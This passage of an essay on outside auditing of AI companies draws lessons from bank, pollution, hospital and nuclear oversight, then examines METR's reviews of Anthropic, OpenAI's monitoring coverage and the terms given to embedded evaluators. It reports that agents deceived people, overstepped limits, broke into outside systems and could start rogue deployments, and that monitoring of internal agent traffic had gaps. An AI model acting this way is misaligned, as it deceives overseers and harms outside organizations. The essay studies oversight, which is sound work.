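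The worry was reasonable, because an examiner who relies on a bank to volunteer information has to stay on good terms with it. INPO's inspectors make a similar bargain, but the Fed, as a regulator, was not supposed to need one. An evaluator at an AI company would also be tempted to keep staff happy if they decided each day what to show her. A right to search the records herself would help more than advice to be tough, because she would depend less on their goodwill. The public would also need some way to see what she found. Bank examination results are confidential, so outsiders learned about these meetings only because an employee secretly recorded them.

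### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

Capture is hard to measure in bank supervision because nobody has an independent record of what an examiner should have reported. It is easier to measure in air pollution audits, since someone else can measure the pollution again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that used such repeat measurements.

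Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent technicians repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

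The old system's audits had become almost uninformative. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Suppose that every plant that failed was in fact over the limit. Then, out of every 100 plants, all 41 that were within the limit passed, but so did 52 of the 59 that were over it. A pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and raised the probability that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 44%.

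Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If this had cut the number of dirty plants that passed by the same proportion, a pass would have meant about an 80% chance that the plant was clean. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so most of the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

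The experiment introduced random assignment, the central fee and the repeated readings together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. I think who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, because a plant that can pick its auditor can reward a lenient one with next year's work even if someone else pays the fee.

More inspections alone did much less. In a related experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Visits that the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution about three times as much as random ones would have, because it had some idea which plants were worst. At Davis-Besse, targeting failed because the NRC was wrong about which plants were worst. A regulator of AI companies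 would probably want to aim most visits at suspected problems and assign a few at random in case its suspicions are wrong.

Safety culture is harder to remeasure than smoke emissions, but a second auditor could pull the same ten launch decisions from a company's files and check whether the first auditor had described them correctly, or interview some of the same staff. Random assignment would also need a pool of competent auditors with no ties to the company, and in AI that pool is small. AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants used to choose their own auditors.

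### Which auditors report violations

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid overtime. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing company, to see whether the number of violations in a report depended on who wrote it.

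Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when a member of the audit team had audited the same factory before. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

This study was observational, and nobody knows how many violations the factories actually had. A factory might have fewer problems on an auditor's second visit because it fixed the ones she found on the first. Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ from those that don't. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences, but not all. Still, the study covered a different industry and many countries, and its result on payment is in the same direction as that of the Gujarat experiment.

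The results on familiarity and experience conflict. A company that replaces its auditors after every visit avoids cosy relationships, but each new auditor has to learn the site again. Auditors can still gain general skill without growing too familiar with one site, because that skill comes from seeing many different factories. An auditor who has visited ten AI companies once each might be more useful than one who has visited a single company ten times, though there may not be ten companies worth visiting.

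### The week the inspectors come

Even an honest, well-trained inspector can be misled if people behave differently while she is there. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), by Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena, measured this effect, known as reactivity, in American hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, sends inspectors without warning for visits that usually last several days. The study compared Medicare patients admitted during these visits with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

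The study covered 1,984 hospitals, with about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks. Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks, and mortality rose again after the inspectors left. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points overall, or roughly one fewer death per 800 admissions, and 0.38 points in major teaching hospitals.

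The patients in both groups were similar, and hospitals did not admit fewer of them during inspections. When the researchers assigned inspection dates at random a thousand times, only about one in 200 of these schedules produced a drop as large as the real one. It is less clear what the staff did differently, because other measures of safety did not change significantly. The researchers could only suggest that staff were more attentive than usual.

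The effect is small, so an accreditation inspector who visited a hospital during such a week would still get a fairly accurate idea of its death rate. But the death rate depends mostly on how ill the patients are. Habits that staff can change at will, such as washing their hands or completing a checklist, could improve far more while someone watches. Cockpit observers try to limit this by promising pilots anonymity, which an inspector with the power to withdraw accreditation cannot do.

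Surprise inspections only partly solve the problem. They stop a hospital from preparing in the weeks before a visit, but everyone knows about the inspectors soon after they arrive. At an AI company, records would help more, because staff wrote last month's messages and approvals before they knew anyone would ask for them. An evaluator could compare how long safety reviews took before she arrived with how long they take while she is there. A sudden improvement would be evidence about ordinary practice that she could not get by watching.

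### Combining the safeguards

Plant owners indirectly pay for the NRC's inspectors, since the agency recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. But an owner cannot choose its inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. An AI company could fund its evaluators in the same way without gaining much influence over them. Independent funding is not enough, though, because Goldman did not choose or employ the New York Fed's examiners and they still held back.

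Repeated checks can be infrequent and still catch false entries. If a second team rechecks a random fifth of an auditor's entries, it has a 20% chance of rechecking a single false entry, a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of five, and an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of ten. This works only if the auditor cannot predict which entries the team will pick and the team goes back to the original evidence. The quality auditors at Davis-Besse provided a second check, but they read the same paperwork as everyone else.

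Who designs the test also matters. American nuclear plants must show that their guards can repel a mock attack. Under the 2026 changes, the NRC still picks the targets and the type of threat, but the owner may write the scenario, subject to the NRC's review. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC plans to observe an exercise that the owner runs. Morgan Lewis reports that the agency will look for unintended consequences during the change. An obvious one is that guards could do well against attacks their own company thought of. An AI company that wrote the attacks for a test of its own safeguards would have the same advantage.

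Rotation is the hardest of these safeguards to get right, because an inspector needs time to learn what is normal at a site and may come to accept it in the process. If two residents served four-year postings that started two years apart, the site would always have one inspector with at least two years' experience and one who had arrived more recently. The newcomer could ask why the filters need changing every day, and her colleague would know that they used to last a month.

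## What evaluators learned from AI companies' internal records

Since 2025, several AI companies have let METR read internal documents, question staff and study models the public could not use. But no evaluator at an AI company has the legal powers of a nuclear plant's resident inspector.

Until then, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release and often saw little else. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The model kept failing for reasons that looked fixable, but METR ran out of time to fix them and could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. Access improved in 2025 with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" on whether the results might be misleading. That November, METR (2025) set out a plan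 to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. A model can do a lot of work inside a company before its release, and some models are never released.

### Four companies in one report

The plan led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

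Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly progress was speeding up. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

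METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

A reader of system cards could have guessed part of this, since METR also drew on those cards and on public benchmarks. The private material added information that no card contained, such as incidents the companies had not published. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies stated that they had not intentionally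 trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could have hidden misbehaviour from the staff who monitor that reasoning. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, a METR researcher spent some weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. That is reasonable in a report on rogue agents, but outsiders often need small unflattering details to judge a culture. The New York Fed's examiner at Goldman Sachs had the same worry about goodwill, although METR, unlike the Fed, published its worry alongside its findings.

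### Private drafts and public reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, sometimes using both the unredacted and public versions. Access to both lets a reviewer check whether the company describes its own evidence fairly, which people who read only the public version cannot do.

The first results were reassuring. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and found its redactions justified on balance and accurately indicated in the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

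METR's May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and part of its evidence was a survey of its staff. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was also small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's published evidence alone.

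The whole argument passed Anthropic's internal review, which is more worrying than one miscounted answer, a mistake any busy team can make. A demanding colleague could have raised most of METR's objections before publication. METR examined only the finished argument, not the meetings where people approved it, so it could not tell whether anyone had objected. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also names internal evidence that the public could not see, such as Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR did not judge whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

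Two reviews of the August report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's review. They started before Anthropic began offering evaluators employee-like access on different terms, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

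For the other review, METR had the private report and a lot of additional data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from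 one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The public sentence was not false, and the public report did disclose some doubt. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. But the public version left out the most important admission. Someone may have wanted to keep the figure on the more comfortable side of two, or may have cut the qualification because it seemed fussy in a long paragraph. The edit history and a conversation with whoever made the cut would help show which. Even so, the two sentences are better evidence about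 culture than most of METR's technical findings, because they show how a private view changed before publication.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On the same day as its second review, METR published a much larger study of the question those sentences were about, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

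The team examined test scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power, headcount, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. It did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not use them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave more access than METR had expected.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

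That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choices METR made in its analysis. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

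METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year, and hiring and other factors for 0.2. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

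Outsiders already had some productivity figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. An earlier claim of a fourfold gain was even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether that figure was the company's institutional view.

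| Figure | What it measures | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 times | How much faster staff felt at their own work, on average, in informal polls | Anthropic's internal chat |
| 8 times | Code per engineer per day, compared with earlier years | Anthropic's published figures |
| 1.9 times | Growth of the combined benchmark score, compared with the earlier rate | METR's analysis, with unreleased models |
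| About 2 times | Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | METR's judgement, partly from redacted evidence |

An engineer who writes code eight times as fast may still wait a week for a training run, so the first two figures can be accurate and still mislead about the last. The unreleased models helped METR more, because they made it much less plausible that Anthropic's capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and then improved at the old pace. The public models alone had left that possibility open. Including the internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

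Readers cannot retrace the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence was removed, but they cannot check the estimate, and METR acknowledged that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For example, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

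Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, called the central finding significant despite its limits. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since a recent system card had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest, and noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Greenblatt follows the companies closely and still guessed low, so published documents were probably a poor guide to the pace inside.

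### Findings about the organizations

Anthropic could be doubling its pace whether its staff are careful or careless. Most of the *Frontier Risk Report* doesn't show how careful staff are either, because it describes what agents can do and are inclined to do. METR's brief investigation of the hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face also focused on the agents' behaviour and reasoning, judging by its title on METR's website. A model that deceives its users may reflect a careless company or a technical problem that no company has solved.

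Monitoring coverage is more direct evidence about the organization, because people decide what to monitor. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI could truthfully publish "we monitor our internal agents" at either end of that range, although the ineligible share would be about four times as large at the low end (25%) as at the high end (6%).

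It is unclear from the figure whether OpenAI already knew about the gap. Managers might have exempted some traffic for a documented reason, or they might have learned of the exemption from METR. To assess the culture, an evaluator would ask for the company's own estimate of coverage before sharing hers. The lack of an estimate would itself be a finding, as it would have been for the contractor traffic that Anthropic left unfiltered for eleven months.

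METR's access also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Staff found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious as the first four.

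Parts of this response look like what Dixon-Woods and colleagues call problem-sensing. Anthropic admitted that its first search was incomplete, explained that it had hurried to disclose quickly, and then searched far more widely than the new case required. But the fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the account is the company's own. It is also hard to say what would have happened without METR. Staff found the missing transcripts because an outsider was about to receive them, so the prospect of access improved the company's records before METR had read any of them, which is a useful kind of reactivity. An outsider should give Anthropic more credit for the wider search than for the discovery that prompted it.

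Whether a company follows through on its commitments may be the most revealing of the three, and METR's estimate came at an awkward time for this question. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and the company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

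As Cotra summarizes the framework, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase has to be plausibly attributable to AI. METR's figures do not quite settle either condition. They compare Anthropic's pace with its average between March 2024 and October 2025, and a faster earlier stretch would be harder to double. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. A strict reader could therefore say that the threshold is still some way off, while a looser reader would say that "plausibly attributable" does not require subtracting the part of the increase that is not due to AI.

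Anthropic had also recently updated its threshold for automated research, according to the list of policy changes in its August report. The company itself decides when it has crossed the threshold. Outsiders now have a dated estimate from someone else, so they can see how long the company takes to declare a crossing and what it does then. An unexplained delay of months would count against its culture, while a prompt declaration would be moderate evidence in its favour, especially if it slowed a valuable model.

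None of these reports describes how staff argued about any of this. METR's interviews were about the speed of research, so an engineer who had failed to get a launch delayed would have had little reason to mention it. The records METR read could support a study of culture, since launch approvals and safety concerns are stored on the same servers as benchmark scores, but evaluators would have to ask for them.

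### Comparing the companies

The *Frontier Risk Report* attributes some information to named companies, but METR let them anonymize or remove the rest and tried not to invite comparisons of their safety. Anonymous findings do very little to help an outsider tell the companies apart. If an outsider thinks each of the four companies independently has a 50% chance of a serious gap in its monitoring, learning that at least one has such a gap raises the probability for any particular company only to 53%. Learning that exactly two do leaves it at 50%. Learning that all four do raises it to 100% for each company, but still doesn't show which is better.

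Such findings can still support a law that applies to every company. But, like the airlines' anonymous cockpit data, they do little to help an investor or a prospective employee choose between two companies.

The companies could also leave the exercise at any point before they approved their information, and METR would not have disclosed that they had left. The four named companies stayed to the end, which counts slightly, and equally, in favor of each. Readers can infer nothing from the absence of xAI, for example, which might not have received an invitation, might have declined it or might have left. METR also noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It might therefore not have noted the redaction of a detail that revealed a lot about how managers treat bad news but little about rogue agents.

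Scrutiny has also been uneven across companies. METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports and a long study of its research, some work on OpenAI's monitoring, and much less on Google and Meta. Because nobody has published a similar check of Meta, outsiders would not necessarily know if it had made an error like the miscounted survey answer found at Anthropic.

Even with equal access, evaluators would need something comparable to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. This seriously hinders grading how dangerous the models are, but is less of an obstacle to judging how the organizations behave. An evaluator could ask all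 four companies what share of their internal agent traffic they monitor, how long their last three serious incidents went unnoticed, and how many launches they delayed over a safety concern in the past year. The evaluator could then check the answers against the records and publish them with each company named.

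## The terms on which evaluators now work inside AI companies

To find out and report how many launches a company delayed over a safety concern, an evaluator needs a contract that lets her see the records, question the people involved and publish the answer. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let evaluators work in their offices, but the contracts differ on all three points.

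### The September pledges

That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded with a similar pledge on September 12 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

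"Employee-like" access can mean many things. An ordinary employee can search the company's chat, message someone on another team and hear over lunch why a launch was delayed, but she cannot publish what she learns. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or longer, needs much of the same freedom to look around and far more freedom to publish.

There had been two short trials, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research group GovAI, describes both. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They planned to stay two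 days but needed six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The material included 1.2 million message-board entries, so they used AI agents for much of the reading. The agents cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes their access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026)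 emphasizes that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company itself does. METR would then know far more about them than someone who only reads system cards. But that level of understanding would not have revealed the hole that existed in the bioweapon filters for eleven months, because the company did not know about it. To find the next such hole, evaluators will have to examine areas that staff no longer check.

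In its study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, METR found that some redactions were difficult to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed. Even an honest notice of a redaction can therefore leave readers unsure what was removed.

Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

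METR's social ties to Anthropic are a reasonable concern, though it has published reviews that embarrassed the company. The concern about METR's lack of power is harder to rebut. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can revoke METR's access, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The New York Fed's experience at Goldman Sachs suggests that legal power is not enough, but an evaluator without it has an added reason to avoid offending the company.

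Anthropic's other large arrangement raises a plainer conflict of interest. On September 18 it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture will try to make the newest models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source of funding exists yet.

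Accenture also makes money from Claude. Under a partnership that Anthropic announced in December 2025, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and the two companies set up a joint business group to sell it to large organizations. Accenture was Anthropic's largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that found Claude unsafe would therefore damage a product that Accenture sells. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may meet that standard on a narrow reading. But Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, just as companies in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment.

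An outsider should give a favourable report from Accenture less weight than the same report from METR, but an unfavourable one more weight, because Accenture would be acting against its own interests by publishing it.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

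Apollo Research studies scheming, meaning an AI model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is nearly four times the labour METR put into its study of Anthropic's research speed. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. It will use selected models, saved versions from different points in training, training data, and records of behaviour that monitors flagged.

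Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower assignment. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI chose the run, but "the largest" is a hard criterion to abuse, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. They have also agreed in principle that METR will test OpenAI's monitors again.

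Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its project with OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but it is probably better seen more as an adviser to OpenAI than as a check on the company.

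The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Systems seen | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's own risk team sees them | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests |
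| Contact with staff | Works in the company's offices | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI knows | Works in the company's offices, with a point of contact for disputes |
| Payment | No fee for its study of research speed | Apollo's general policy is to charge a market rate | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who selects the evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person |
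| Redaction right | Certain sensitive findings, with no veto over conclusions | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Who receives the findings | The public, with redactions | The public, in two reports with redactions | The public, with redactions, and a board committee in full |
| Right to say what the company refused | Redactions, in the study of research speed | Redactions and refused confirmations of what staff said | Refused access, and restrictions that affected the conclusions |

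Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out its usual payment terms. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on its results, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most direct incentive to please a client, but Apollo may still hope to be hired again. Transluce receives no fee but has a similar incentive. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details of that access. A harsh first report could make those negotiations harder.

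The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction in the table. OpenAI uses these models before the public knows they exist, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside the company at the time. Transluce can study at least one internal-only model, but its public report will cover only released models. If half the serious problems appeared only in internal models, the ban would weaken a report of no serious problems as much as secretly suppressing half the adverse findings did in the earlier invented example, even though OpenAI would not be singling out bad results for removal.

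Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company, and the evaluators can also take disputes to it directly. The public will have to infer the committee's reaction from what OpenAI does next.

### What an evaluator may repeat

An embedded evaluator will learn much of what it knows about a company from conversation, and Apollo's contract restricts how it can use that information. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

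Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If it had no access to the logs, it could ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declined, Apollo's report would mention an unconfirmed point about monitoring.

There are good reasons for this rule. Engineers are sometimes wrong about systems they do not run, and the company should have a chance to correct an error before it reaches the public. An attestation is also worth more than a remark, because the company is accountable for it. California law already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a false attestation on that subject could have legal consequences.

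The rule works much better for technical facts than for culture. Suppose the engineer adds that nobody reported the gap because the last person who delayed a launch lost her project. There may be no log to check, and a company's lawyers probably wouldn't attest to such a claim. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation, but lawyers would also decline to confirm a false rumour, so the refusal alone would be weak evidence. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested, on what subjects, and how many OpenAI declined.

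OpenAI also keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If someone who is not on the list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. That makes it difficult for a worried employee to approach them discreetly. Suppose three people know that a team skipped a safety test, and the list includes one employee in ten, chosen without regard to what they know. The chance that at least one of the three is on the list is only 27%. It would be higher if the list were made up of people who work on the relevant systems, and lower if managers had left out known critics.

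Several AI safety researchers criticized these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if she has reason to think it exists, and that reason often comes from a casual remark.

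Chat messages would also show whether staff argued about a bad test result, joked about it or did not react. Anthropic let Mythos 5 search its Slack to check a draft risk report, so a company can evidently grant such access when it trusts the reader. Giving outsiders the same access is riskier because the channels contain trade secrets, customers' information and private complaints about colleagues. Limiting the search to safety channels and running it on the company's own computers would reduce that risk.

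OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can seek statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

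Both sides can be right, because Ahmad was describing access to models and the critics mostly wanted access to people. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since Transluce itself says it does not have employee-like access. But it is too early to call the pledge broken, because OpenAI describes these pilots as a first phase.

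### Why evaluators want to be inside

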